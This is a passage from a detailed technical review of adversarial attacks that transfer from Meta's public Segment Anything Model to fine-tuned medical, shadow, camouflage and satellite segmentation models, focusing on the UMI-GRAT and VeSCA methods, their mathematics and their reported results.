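The difference between these two gradients is what Xia and colleagues call the deviation. With two blocks, multiplying out the brackets gives:

g_victim − g_SAM = ∇L · (J₂H₁ + H₂J₁ + H₂H₁)

Every term on the right contains at least one unknown update. The 12 blocks of ViT-B produce 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 such terms, so small changes in many blocks can add up to a large one. Xia and colleagues conclude that simply maximising the embedding distance on SAM does not push the pixels in the best direction for attacking the victim model. Their remedy, the gradient robust loss, uses random noise to imitate the unknown updates.

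This result shows that fine-tuning generally changes the gradient, but not by how much, and it doesn't bound how much transfer the attacker loses. Even a large deviation need not weaken the attack. If fine-tuning made every slope in every block 5 percent steeper, the victim's gradient after 12 blocks would be 1.05¹² ≈ 1.8 times SAM's, so the deviation would be 80 percent as large as SAM's gradient. But I-FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and the signs would be unchanged, so the attacker would take the same step with either gradient.

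The formula is also simplified. Both products use the values of y inside the victim, but a real attacker runs the image through SAM, where these values are different, so the slopes Jᵢ and the loss gradient ∇L differ too. Lu, Yu and colleagues derive the same expression for video encoders with the same simplification. The two papers share three authors, so the second derivation isn't an independent check.

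### An example with two pixels

A very small model shows what makes a perturbation survive. Suppose that an "encoder" reads two pixel values and outputs a single number:

f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂

Both weights are positive, so the attacker increases the output most by raising both pixels by ε. This perturbation, ε(1, 1), raises the output by 3ε + ε = 4ε. Suppose a developer then fine-tunes the model, and the attacker uses the same perturbation against the fine-tuned version. The table shows three possible outcomes. The size of the update is the length of the vector from the old weights to the new ones.

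| Weights after fine-tuning | Size of update | Shift from the old perturbation | Largest possible shift | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 3ε | 3ε | 100% |
| (5, 3) | 2.83 | 8ε | 8ε | 100% |
| (2.5, −1) | 2.06 | 1.5ε | 3.5ε | 43% |

In the last case, the best perturbation would be ε(1, −1), so the old one pushes the second pixel the wrong way and cancels part of its own effect. The update to (5, 3) is larger, but the old perturbation is still the best one because both weights remain positive. Whether the gradient changes sign matters more than how large the update is.

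How much a sign change matters depends on the pixel's weight. If fine-tuning produced (3, −0.1), the old perturbation would still achieve 2.9ε of a possible 3.1ε. The general rule follows from the linear approximation that Demontis and colleagues use. If s is the share of the victim's total gradient, in absolute value, that lies at pixels where the sign differs from SAM's, then:

share kept = 1 − 2s

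Each pixel with the wrong sign counts twice, because the attacker loses its contribution and the same amount is subtracted from the rest. If s is the share of the gradient at such pixels, the share kept is 1 − 2s. For weights of (2.5, −1), s = 1/3.5 ≈ 0.29 and the share kept is 0.43. If half of the gradient lies at pixels with the wrong sign, the perturbation achieves nothing on average.

Demontis and colleagues mainly analyse perturbations with a limit on their overall length instead of on each pixel. Under that limit, the attacker keeps a share of the possible shift equal to the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. In their experiments, which included handwritten digits and Android malware, attacks transferred better from surrogates whose gradients were closer to the victim's. The size of the victim's gradient also matters. With a per-pixel limit of ε and weights of (2.5,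 0.5), the attacker keeps all of the possible shift, but that shift has fallen from 4ε to 3ε.

Unlike the slopes in the linear example, those of SAM's encoder depend on the image and change as the attack alters it. A ten-step attack recomputes the gradient on SAM at each step, so it may move further and further from the path it would have taken on the victim. The linear approximation is reliable only when the perturbation is small or the model is nearly linear.

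In the example, the weights are also the gradient, so the update shows which signs have changed. In a deep network, one changed weight in an early block can affect the gradient at many pixels. We therefore can't tell how many signs will change just from knowing whether the update is a small one from LoRA or a large one from full fine-tuning.

Finally, the attacker may not need anything close to the largest possible shift. Croce and Hein severely damaged SAM's performance with ε = 1, while Xia and colleagues allow ε = 10. At ε = 10, a perturbation may lose much of its effect in transfer and still ruin the mask.

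### How much fine-tuning changes a model

Experiments on other models suggest that fine-tuning often leaves a model's internal features largely unchanged. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 3 language model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets, saving copies along the way, and compared the features that 13 versions of the model computed for the same text. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 for every pair of versions, compared with below 0.05 for language models that different developers had trained independently.

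Attacks that inserted learned vectors into one version's computation also worked consistently on the others, but mostly failed between independent models. Attacks on SAM change pixels instead, so they don't depend on two models arranging their features in the same way. Rotating all of SAM's embeddings, for example, wouldn't change the distance between the clean and perturbed ones. The relevant finding is therefore the small change in features, although these models were fine-tuned for at most 800 steps.

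*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) computed perturbations on a public image encoder and tested them on classifiers fine-tuned from that encoder on STL10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. The attack remained effective. The paper's explanation is that the encoder was already close to convergence after its original training, so fine-tuning changed its weights very little. This explanation may not extend to CT scans, which look much less like the photographs SAM learned from.

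Similar features don't guarantee similar gradients either, because two encoders can produce closely matching features for ordinary images and still respond differently to small changes in them. MobileSAM's encoder was trained to imitate SAM's embeddings, yet Shen and colleagues' perturbations transferred to it only partly.

### Shared adversarial subspaces

Perturbations also transfer between models that have no weights in common, so shared weights cannot fully explain transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) proposes that each model is vulnerable to a region of perturbations, called an adversarial subspace, and that the subspaces of different models overlap. The more independent directions a subspace spans, the more likely it is to intersect another model's subspace.

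One way to estimate how many directions there are is to look for perturbations that are at right angles to one another and each increase the loss enough to cause an error. The gradient gives the steepest direction, but others may be steep enough. If a perturbation needs only a fraction α of the steepest direction's effect, the number of available directions is 1/α², rounded down and limited by the number of pixels. For example, if one fifth of the effect is enough, there are 25 directions.

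They tested this with networks that classify handwritten digits. For two fully connected networks, an average of 44.28 directions fooled the first, and 24.87 of those also fooled the second. Random combinations of these directions fooled the first network 99 percent of the time and the second 89 percent. The overlap was much smaller for two convolutional networks, where 15.18 directions fooled the first and only 2.24 of those also fooled the second.

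They also measured how far an image has to move in the direction of the attack before a model changes its answer. This distance averaged 1.64, and it differed between two models by only 0.32 on average. Their perturbations had a length of 5, well beyond what was needed to change both models' answers. These perturbations were large, though. Spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, a length of 5 changes each pixel by about 46 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with the limit of 10 in Xia and colleagues' tests.

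This account complements the gradient analysis. A perturbation computed on SAM may point well away from the victim's steepest direction and still fall within the region that fools it. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, use this idea by searching for a whole region of harmful perturbations instead of a single one. They also draw on the gradient explanation, attributing inconsistent gradient directions to differences between SAM's features and the downstream model's.

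*Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) describes another theory, that attacks transfer because different models learn the same "non-robust features" (patterns that help with a task but that a small perturbation can change). *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) lists similar weights as another possible reason, but cites evidence that separately trained ImageNet models don't have similar weights. A model fine-tuned from SAM, however, starts from SAM's weights.

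Tramèr and colleagues studied models that share a task and training data but not weights. SAM and a medical model built from it largely share weights but differ in task and training data, so the overlap measured between digit classifiers is a poor guide to theirs. SAM's three encoder sizes are more comparable to the digit classifiers, since they share a task and training data. The weaker transfer between them suggests that shared weights give the attacker a substantial advantage beyond any overlap between similar models.

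Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which transfer fails. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60 percent of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3, a pattern that a quadratic model can use but a linear one can't. Both models remained easy to fool, but neither model's perturbations worked on the other. Similarly, a downstream model that learns to rely on cues that SAM ignores could resist perturbations computed on SAM while remaining vulnerable to perturbations computed on the downstream model itself.

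## How did the first attack on fine-tuned versions work, and what did it show?

Xia and colleagues published their attack, UMI-GRAT ("universal meta-initialized and gradient robust adversarial attack"), at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. It differs from the ordinary encoder attack in two ways. The perturbation starts from a pattern that already disrupts SAM on most photographs, and the attack then maximises a modified loss that is meant to depend less on SAM's exact weights. The attacker computes the starting pattern once, in advance, and runs only the second step for each image.

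### The starting perturbation

The starting perturbation δ has to disrupt SAM when added to most photographs, without further changes, like Croce and Hein's universal perturbation. It also has to need only a few more steps on any particular image to produce a strong attack on the downstream model. The attacker can't test the second requirement without the downstream model and its data, so Xia and colleagues use SAM and ordinary photographs instead, and hope that the result transfers to the downstream model.

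They compute δ on SAM's ViT-H encoder from 20,000 images, half from SA-1B and half from ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs for training classifiers. They make seven passes through the images, starting each with two copies of δ. They update the first copy with five I-FGSM steps on each image in turn, to push the perturbed image's embedding away from the clean one. They give the second copy only the smallest change that moves the embedding past a fixed threshold. To find that change, they start with a very tight limit on the pixel values and relax it until the attack succeeds.

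They then combine the copies with a rule called Reptile, which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, designed for a different purpose. They wanted initial weights from which a network could learn a new task quickly. Reptile trains the network on one task, moves the initial weights part of the way towards the trained ones, and repeats this with other tasks. Xia and colleagues apply the rule to a perturbation instead of weights, and to two objectives instead of many tasks. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the two copies after training, the update is:

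δ ← δ + η · ½ [ (δ₁ − δ) + (δ₂ − δ) ]

Collecting the terms gives:

δ ← (1 − η) · δ + η · (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2

The step size η is 1, so the old δ cancels out and the new one is the average of the two copies. If a pixel's perturbation was 4 and the copies end at 8 and 2, the new value is 5. With η = 0.5, it would have been 4.5. In practice, this stage runs two universal attacks side by side and averages them, and does this seven times.

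Nichol and colleagues show why such a rule can favour fast learning. If training takes only one gradient step per task, Reptile is the same as ordinary training on all the tasks together. With several steps, it also favours starting points where gradients from different batches of the same task point in similar directions, so a step that helps with one batch helps with the others. In their example, a network must reproduce a random sine wave from ten of its points. The waves average out to zero, so ordinary training on all of them teaches the network little more than to output zero. A network trained with Reptile also outputs roughly zero at first, but after 32 gradient steps on ten points from a new wave, it follows that wave closely.

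It is unclear how much UMI-GRAT gains from this. The analysis assumes small, plain gradient steps, while the attack uses only the sign of each gradient and clips the result. Xia and colleagues also don't compare their starting perturbation with an ordinary universal one, so we can't tell from their results whether Reptile improved it.

### The attack on one image

A CT slice looks very different from the photographs behind the starting perturbation. The attack therefore begins with one adaptation step, based on this quantity:

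L_adp = ‖ mean( f(x) ) − ȳ ‖

Here f(x) is SAM's embedding of the image and ȳ is the average embedding of natural images. According to Xia and colleagues, the step reduces the difference between the two. Their printed algorithm adds the sign of the gradient, which would increase the difference, so either the formula or the explanation contains an error. The step changes each pixel value by 4. They add the step to δ and clip the sum to the budget of ε = 10.

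The main attack then takes ten steps of size 2, with momentum. These steps can change a pixel's perturbation from −10 to +10, the full permitted range, so the attack can completely reverse the starting perturbation wherever SAM's gradient consistently points the other way.

These ten steps maximise the gradient robust loss. Split the encoder into m blocks, as in the gradient analysis, and let dᵢ be the difference between block i's output for the perturbed image and for the clean one. An ordinary encoder attack maximises the size of the last difference, dₘ. The new loss adds the earlier ones with random weights:

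L_GR = ‖ dₘ + (1/(m − 1)) · Σᵢ rᵢdᵢ ‖, with i running from 1 to m − 1

The attack draws new random weights rᵢ from a normal distribution at every step. Suppose there are three blocks and the differences are single numbers, 2, 6 and 10. With weights of 1 and −1, the expression inside the bars is 10 + ½(2 − 6) = 8. With weights of −0.5 and 1.5, it is 10 + ½(−1 + 9) = 14. The last block always counts in full, while the contribution of the earlier blocks changes in size and sign from step to step.

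Xia and colleagues use random noise to represent the unknown effect of fine-tuning. They model the change in each block's gradients as a random multiple of SAM's own gradients. A perturbation that keeps working while these multiples vary should also work after the real change.

However, the loss follows only loosely from this idea. The derivation drops every term that contains more than one random factor. If each factor is a single number, the remaining terms only change the length of SAM's gradient, which would not affect an attack that uses only the gradient's signs. The loss has an effect because it measures the intermediate differences without first passing them through the later blocks.

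A short calculation suggests another way to understand it. Suppose the weights are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and the loss uses the ordinary Euclidean length. The average of its square is then:

‖dₘ‖² + σ²/(m − 1)² · Σᵢ ‖dᵢ‖²

On average, the loss rewards disturbing every layer of the encoder as well as its output. Researchers had already used intermediate layers to make attacks on classifiers transfer better. Those attacks look for the best direction to move the features. Xia and colleagues distinguish their method from them, but the two approaches may be more similar than the derivation suggests.

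The modified loss adds little computation. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, with SAM's ViT-B encoder and images of 512 × 512 pixels, an attack took 0.36 seconds on average, compared with 0.32 for MI-FGSM. These times exclude the starting perturbation, which the attacker has to compute only once. Its first copy alone needs 7 × 20,000 × 5 = 700,000 gradient steps, which would take about six hours at the speed of that test, and longer on the much larger ViT-H encoder.

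### The CT, shadow and camouflage models

The medical model attacked is SAMed, which Zhang and Liu (2023) introduced in *Customized Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Segmentation*. They froze SAM's ViT-B encoder and added rank-4 LoRA matrices to the query and value matrices in every block, which help determine what information each patch takes from the others. SAMed marks eight abdominal organs on each slice of a CT scan without a prompt. The LoRA matrices are small but clearly improve its accuracy. Its average Dice score is 81.88 out of 100, but only 67.95 if training changes the decoder and leaves the encoder as it was.

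Xia and colleagues describe the medical data as 3,779 CT scans. Zhang and Liu explain that these are slices from 30 scans, and that they used 18 scans for training and 12 for testing. The scores without an attack are identical in the two papers, so the attack results probably come from the same trained model and the same 12 scans.

The shadow and camouflage victim models both use SAM-Adapter, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues presented in *SAM Fails to Segment Anything?* (2023). SAM-Adapter freezes the ViT-H encoder and trains a small network to give each of its blocks extra input. The small network receives the image's patch vectors and its high-frequency component, which contains edges and other fine detail.

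The two versions have the same design, but adaptation improves shadow detection much more than camouflage detection. On shadows, SAM alone has a balanced error rate of 40.51 percent, not much better than the 50 percent a blank prediction would get, and adaptation reduces it to 1.43 percent. On COD10K, the largest of the three camouflage datasets, SAM alone already has a structure measure of 0.783, and adaptation raises it to 0.883.

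Xia and colleagues describe the victim models' decoders as fully retrained, but both designs start from SAM's decoder. Zhang and Liu fine-tune it with a modified output stage, and Chen and colleagues initialise their decoder with SAM's weights and then train it further. The victim models are therefore more similar to SAM than that description suggests, although the attack does not use the decoder.

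### How much damage the attack did

Every attack in the table uses SAM as the surrogate, ε = 10 and ten steps. DMI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image. PGN averages gradients over nearby versions of the image and searches for perturbations that still work after small further changes. ILPD targets an intermediate layer. BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. In tests on classifiers, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (2023) found that shuffling and rotating each helped perturbations transfer, and that combining them worked best.

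| Attack | CT: Dice | CT: Hausdorff distance | Shadows: error (%) | COD10K: Sα | CAMO: Sα | CHAMELEON: Sα |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 20.64 | 1.43 | 0.883 | 0.847 | 0.896 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 64.42 | 4.31 | 0.372 | 0.331 | 0.352 |
| DMI-FGSM | 34.51 | 74.20 | 4.39 | 0.435 | 0.395 | 0.416 |
| PGN | 43.15 | 58.03 | 5.16 | 0.368 | 0.336 | 0.340 |
| BSR | 25.7 | 94.48 | 5.20 | 0.414 | 0.372 | 0.402 |
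| ILPD | 33.65 | 65.98 | 4.40 | 0.366 | 0.310 | 0.327 |
| UMI-GRAT | 5.22 | 111.87 | 12.46 | 0.360 | 0.329 | 0.332 |

On CT scans, even plain MI-FGSM halves the Dice score, without a special starting point or loss. BSR lowers the score to 25.7, and UMI-GRAT lowers it to 5.22, where the model marks almost nothing correctly. MI-FGSM matters most for assessing the risk, because an attacker could have run it as soon as Meta released SAM.

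The shadow model withstands the attacks better. UMI-GRAT raises its error almost ninefold, to 12.46 percent, but that is still far below the 40.51 percent that SAM scores without adaptation on unaltered images. Under MI-FGSM, the shadow model's error is 4.31 percent, lower than the 8.60 percent that Chen and colleagues list for an older, purpose-built shadow detector on clean images. Qin and colleagues later reran UMI-GRAT, again with SAM's encoder as the surrogate, and got a similar error of 11.96 percent for the shadow model, but they did not retest the CT model.

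On camouflaged objects, UMI-GRAT is barely stronger than MI-FGSM, lowering the structure measure on COD10K by 0.523 compared with 0.511. ILPD beats UMI-GRAT by this measure on the other two datasets. All these attacks leave the adapted model far below the 0.783 that unadapted SAM scores on clean COD10K images.

Combining UMI-GRAT with the other attacks gives uneven results. Adding ILPD lowers the CT Dice score further, to 3.52, and raises the shadow error to 15.56 percent. Adding PGN raises the shadow error to 33.98 percent, by far the highest in any test, but makes the CT attack weaker than UMI-GRAT alone. Adding BSR slightly strengthens the CT attack but lowers the shadow error to 7.00 percent.

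Xia and colleagues report no error bars for these main results because they judged that the extra runs would take too much computation, but they did repeat the attacks with five random seeds on a subset of the images. The CT Dice score was 31.35 ± 1.11 under MI-FGSM and 2.01 ± 0.28 under UMI-GRAT, so randomness in the attack can't explain the gap. The ranking of the older methods was less stable, with DMI-FGSM, BSR and ILPD almost level on this subset at Dice scores between 27 and 29. The combination with PGN raised the shadow error to only 16.41 percent, half the figure from the main test. Each task has only one trained victim model, so the repeated runs don't measure variation between victims.

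### Which part of UMI-GRAT does the work

Xia and colleagues also tested the starting perturbation and the loss separately, adding each to MI-FGSM and to PGN.

| Attack | CT: Dice | Shadows: error (%) | COD10K: Sα |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 |
| with starting perturbation | 37.54 | 4.72 | 0.361 |
| with gradient robust loss | 6.34 | 8.07 | 0.369 |
| with both (UMI-GRAT) | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 |
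| PGN | 43.15 | 5.16 | 0.368 |
| with starting perturbation | 41.13 | 6.46 | 0.352 |
| with gradient robust loss | 15.51 | 10.36 | 0.363 |
| with both | 9.62 | 33.98 | 0.358 |

The loss accounts for nearly all of the improvement on CT scans. Used alone, it lowers the Dice score under MI-FGSM from 40.83 to 6.34, while the starting perturbation alone lowers it only to 37.54. If an attacker skipped the offline stage, the Dice score would be about one point higher.

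On shadows, the starting perturbation and the loss raise the error more when combined than the sum of their separate effects. With MI-FGSM, the starting perturbation alone adds 0.41 points to the error and the loss alone adds 3.76, but together they add 8.15. With PGN, the combined increase is more than four times the sum of the separate ones. On camouflage, only the starting perturbation makes a noticeable difference, and that difference is small.

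Xia and colleagues explain this pattern by how much the fine-tuned models differ from SAM. The loss helps most when fine-tuning has substantially changed the model's responses, as for CT scans and shadows. The starting perturbation reflects weaknesses of SAM itself, so it helps when the attacked model still behaves much like SAM.

The starting perturbation may have had little effect on the CT model, SAMed, because it came from the ViT-H encoder and SAMed uses ViT-B, rather than because CT scans differ from photographs. A difference in encoders can't explain the shadow result, because the shadow model uses ViT-H and the starting perturbation alone had little effect on it too.

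### How far the embeddings move

To check whether the damage starts in the encoder, Xia and colleagues measured how far each attack moved the embeddings in SAM and in the fine-tuned models. MI-FGSM moved the embeddings of CT scans and shadow photographs a long way in SAM but much less in the fine-tuned models. UMI-GRAT reduced this gap. For camouflaged objects, there was almost no gap with either attack. The paper shows these distances only in plots, for a random subset of the images.

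The shadow and camouflage models keep the same frozen ViT-H encoder and use the same kind of adapter, yet MI-FGSM transferred almost completely to one and much less to the other. The type of fine-tuning therefore isn't enough to predict how vulnerable a model will be. What the adapters had to learn seems to matter more. SAM could already find many camouflaged animals but could barely pick out shadows, so the shadow adapters probably changed the encoder's behaviour more. However, the gap may also come from the different test images or the length of training, since Chen and colleagues trained the shadow model for 90 passes through its data and the camouflage model for 20.

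Embedding distances in two models are also not strictly comparable. If fine-tuning halved every number in the embedding and the new decoder doubled them again, an attack would move the embedding half as far but do the same damage. The falling Dice scores are better evidence of harm, and the distances mainly help locate it.

Xia and colleagues also tested the gradient explanation more directly. For CT scans, they attacked SAM and SAMed separately, with full access to each, and measured the cosine similarity between the two perturbations. The similarity was higher with the gradient robust loss than with MI-FGSM or ILPD, as it should be if the method makes the attack less dependent on fine-tuning.

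### Transfer between SAM's encoder sizes

The three sizes of SAM's encoder have different weights, so they can be used to test transfer without fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues used 500 images from SA-1B and ran SAM to segment everything in each image automatically. The table gives mean IoU in percent, and lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Attack | Victim: ViT-B | Victim: ViT-L | Victim: ViT-H |
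|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | MI-FGSM | 5.23 | 24.12 | 34.96 |
| ViT-B | UMI-GRAT | 2.21 | 9.27 | 15.41 |
| ViT-L | MI-FGSM | 21.11 | 4.03 | 25.10 |
| ViT-L | UMI-GRAT | 23.05 | 2.40 | 28.67 |
| ViT-H | MI-FGSM | 29.35 | 24.71 | 6.51 |
| ViT-H | UMI-GRAT | 25.26 | 18.12 | 2.25 |

UMI-GRAT transfers far better than MI-FGSM when the surrogate is ViT-B, and moderately better when it is ViT-H. When the surrogate is ViT-L, UMI-GRAT transfers worse to both of the other encoders. The ViT-B victim scores 23.05 percent under UMI-GRAT, compared with 21.11 percent under MI-FGSM, and the ViT-H victim scores 28.67 percent, compared with 25.10 percent. Xia and colleagues conclude that the choice of surrogate is critical, but they don't explain why ViT-L behaves differently.

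The researchers' description indicates that they started every attack from the perturbation they had computed on ViT-H. If so, the attack from ViT-L on ViT-H started with a pattern computed on the victim itself, which makes it more surprising that it did worse than MI-FGSM. The good result from ViT-B to ViT-H would also be weaker evidence of transfer, because that attack didn't rely on ViT-B alone. The improvement from ViT-B to ViT-L is better evidence, since neither part of the attack used ViT-L's weights.

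In every row, the attack works best on the encoder used as its surrogate. MI-FGSM leaves mean IoU at 4 to 7 percent on that encoder and at 21 to 35 percent on encoders of other sizes.

### Which SAM did the attacker use?

The cross-size results make it important to know whether the attacker's encoder matched the victim's in size in the main experiments. Xia and colleagues say the surrogate was the open-source SAM but don't give its size. They ran the CT experiments on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and the others on one with 48, which weakly suggests a ViT-B surrogate for CT scans and a ViT-H surrogate for the rest.

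If the encoder sizes matched, the results apply to an attacker who knows which SAM the developer started from or guesses correctly among three. If they didn't match, the CT result is more alarming, because the perturbation still worked after both fine-tuning and a change of encoder.

### The missing unrelated surrogate

No experiment in the paper uses a surrogate unrelated to SAM. Xia and colleagues ran every attack in the main comparison on SAM, including the older ones by other researchers. The comparison therefore shows which attack makes the best use of SAM, but not how much an attacker gains from having access to SAM.

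Some of the damage might not depend on shared weights. Perturbations often transfer between unrelated networks, so one made on any large vision transformer might disturb a CT model to some degree. SAMed might also be fragile enough that random noise within the same budget would lower its score. Noise of this size had little effect on SAM in Han and colleagues' test, but Xia and colleagues report no results for noise on the specialist models.

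The missing control, which would be easy to run, is the same attack with the same images and budget on an encoder of similar size that has no connection to SAM. UMI-GRAT lowers the CT Dice score by 76.66 points, from 81.88 to 5.22. If adversarial images made with the unrelated encoder lowered it to 60, nearly 22 of those points, or 29 percent, would be possible without SAM's weights. If they lowered it only to 80, shared weights would explain almost all of the drop.

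Researchers could also test the perturbations from SAM on CT models that weren't built from it. Zhang and Liu compared SAMed with several such models on the same scans, including U-Net and TransUNet. If those models failed as badly as SAMed, the danger would not come from building on SAM. An attack computed directly on SAMed would show how much damage is possible with full access to the model. Xia and colleagues ran that attack to compare perturbations, but they don't report the resulting Dice score.

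The cross-size test is the nearest substitute, and it suggests that having the right weights helps a great deal. But its targets are versions of SAM segmenting photographs, so it doesn't show how much of the 76.66 points on CT scans comes from shared weights and how much from ordinary transfer.

The experiments also cover a narrow range of fine-tuning. The gradient analysis applies to any kind of fine-tuning, but none of the attacked models was fully fine-tuned. They all keep SAM's encoder weights frozen and add small trained parts. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only SAM and models derived from it, and that they offer no effective defence.

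## What did the 2025 follow-up attack add?

Qin and colleagues presented VeSCA (Vertex-Refining Simplicial Complex Attack) at the computer-vision conference ICCV in October 2025, a year after UMI-GRAT. The attacker again has only the public SAM encoder and the image, and the stated budget is still ε = 10. VeSCA applies the idea of shared adversarial subspaces by describing a region of harmful perturbations and drawing the attack from it. Qin and colleagues also tested two kinds of victim that Xia and colleagues did not: a satellite-image model whose developers retrained SAM's entire encoder, and a system that uses SAM without retraining it.

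### A region made of simplices

A simplex is the simplest solid shape with a given number of corners, or vertices. With three vertices it is a triangle, and with four it is a tetrahedron. In VeSCA, each vertex is a perturbed copy of the image, and every point in the simplex is a weighted average of its M vertices:

x_adv = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … + ω_M x_M, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

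Suppose a simplex has three vertices and the attack draws the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A pixel has the value 120 in the clean image and 130, 110 and 126 in the three vertices. Its value in the sampled image is:

0.5 × 130 + 0.3 × 110 + 0.2 × 126 = 123.2

The pixel changes by only 3.2 in the sample, although every vertex changed it by at least 6. If all three vertices had raised it to 130, its value in the sample would also be 130. Averaging keeps the changes that the vertices share and shrinks the others. If every vertex is within the perturbation budget, so is every sample.

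VeSCA builds four tetrahedra for each image, which together form a simplicial complex, and draws the final adversarial image at random from this set. It tries to make the average embedding distance over the set large, so that almost any sample will work. The set is a very small part of the space of possible perturbations, because a tetrahedron extends in only three independent directions, while an image at SAM's input size has about 3.1 million colour values.

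### Building the region

The attack computes the first vertex with ten steps of MI-FGSM, using this objective:

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₁ − ‖f(x + δ) − ȳ‖₁

Here f(x) is SAM's embedding of the image and ȳ is the average embedding of 40 random images from SA-1B. The first term pushes the embedding away from the clean one, and the second pulls it towards that of a typical SAM training image. Qin and colleagues call this domain re-adaptation. They argue that SAM's gradients become unreliable when the image looks unlike SAM's training data. The second term also gives the attack a target, which had helped earlier perturbations transfer between encoders. UMI-GRAT also uses an average embedding, but only in a single step before the main attack.

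Each of the other three tetrahedra starts from a scrambled version of this first vertex. To scramble the vertex, the attack cuts it into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, rotates each patch by a random angle, and rearranges them. At SAM's input size, each patch is 16 × 16 pixels, the same size SAM's encoder uses. The aim is to disrupt the spatial relationships between patches that a vision transformer relies on.

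VeSCA then adds three more vertices to each tetrahedron, one at a time. A new vertex starts at the centre of the existing ones, which stay fixed, and takes ten steps with momentum. At every step, the attack draws several random points from the simplex, including the new vertex, and averages their embedding distances. It then moves the new vertex in the direction that raises this average.

From the third vertex onwards, the attack also rewards volume:

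maximise (average embedding distance) + λ · log V

Without the second term, a new vertex could settle right beside the old ones, and the region would shrink to little more than a single perturbation. V is the area of a triangle or the volume of a tetrahedron, and λ controls how much it counts. The attack computes V from the distances between the vertices:

V² = (−1)^M · CM / ( ((M − 1)!)² · 2^(M−1) )

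CM is the Cayley–Menger determinant, a number calculated from a table of the squared distances. For a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5, CM is −576. With M = 3, this gives V² = 576 / 16 = 36, so the area is 6, as expected for a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4.

It is unclear from the published algorithm how VeSCA stays within the budget. Its ten steps of size 1 can move a pixel value by 10, but the starting point for a new vertex may already differ from the clean image by 10, so the total change could reach 20. The written objective rules this out, but the supplement's step-by-step algorithm has no clipping to enforce it. Scrambling the patches of a whole image would also break the limit, unless the code scrambles only the perturbation or clips the result afterwards. If the code does neither, VeSCA had a larger budget than the attacks it was compared with. Readers could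 not check this as of February 2026, because the project's repository, Seveone's *SAM_VeSCA*, contained only a note that the code would be tidied up soon.

### VeSCA against seven other attacks

ANDA describes the harmful region with a normal distribution instead of simplices, and MANDA is a stronger version of ANDA. In the table of main results, higher numbers are worse for the victim in the shadow column, and lower numbers are worse in the others.

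| Attack | Shadows: error (%) | CAMO: Sα | CHAMELEON: Sα | Roads: recall (%) | Grounded SAM: precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 0.847 | 0.896 | 67.9 | 51.3 |
| Attack-SAM | 1.43 | 0.658 | 0.615 | 47.1 | 46.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 3.01 | 0.372 | 0.342 | 34.1 | 42.1 |
| ILPD | 4.60 | 0.346 | 0.338 | 30.1 | 40.6 |
| BSR | 4.99 | 0.420 | 0.363 | 28.6 | 36.1 |
| ANDA | 3.32 | 0.342 | 0.340 | 32.4 | 37.2 |
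| MANDA | 4.26 | 0.331 | 0.335 | 29.5 | 32.3 |
| UMI-GRAT | 11.96 | 0.335 | 0.322 | 23.0 | 32.8 |
| VeSCA | 13.23 | 0.316 | 0.317 | 20.0 | 28.9 |

VeSCA does the most damage in every column, usually by a small margin. The abstract reports a 12.7 percent improvement over earlier methods, but that is the relative gain on road recall, not an average over all the tests. VeSCA lowers road recall to 20.0 percent and UMI-GRAT, the second-best attack, lowers it to 23.0, a difference of 2.9 percentage points. VeSCA removed 47.9 points of recall and UMI-GRAT removed 44.9, so VeSCA did about 6 percent more damage. Across all seven scores in the paper, which include mean absolute error on the two camouflage datasets, the relative gains range from 1.2 to 12.7 percent and average about 6 percent.

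On camouflaged objects, all the attacks on the encoder do similar damage. Qin and colleagues suggest that these photographs resemble SAM's training images, so even simple perturbations transfer well. The scores may also be close to the lowest that a failed prediction normally gets, in which case a better attack could hardly reduce them further.

The table omits a stronger attack on the shadow model. Xia and colleagues raised the model's error to 15.56 percent by combining UMI-GRAT with ILPD, compared with 13.23 percent for VeSCA. The two tests aren't identical, since the model's error without an attack was 1.43 percent in theirs and 1.01 percent in VeSCA's. Still, VeSCA has its own image transformation built in, so a combined version of UMI-GRAT would have been a fairer comparison than the plain one.

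The table has no error bars either. Qin and colleagues separately compared the centre of each region with five random points from it. The attack's performance differed by up to about 11 percent on CHAMELEON and by less than 10 percent in most other cases. These differences were smaller than MANDA's, which the researchers take as evidence that VeSCA finds a more uniformly harmful region. But the differences are about as large as VeSCA's lead over the second-best attack.

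Attack-SAM transfers worst by a wide margin. It is the only attack in the table that computes its perturbation on all of SAM, including the decoder. Qin and colleagues conclude that such perturbations overfit to details of the complete model that the downstream models don't share. This explanation fits the shadow, camouflage and road models, which all have retrained or new decoders. It fits Grounded SAM less well, because that system keeps SAM's decoder and Attack-SAM still barely affects it. A mismatch in prompts may better explain the Grounded SAM result, since Attack-SAM was designed to erase the mask for prompts the attacker already knows.

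Because these tests leave out the CT model, they neither confirm nor weaken UMI-GRAT's most dramatic result.

### A model with a fully retrained encoder

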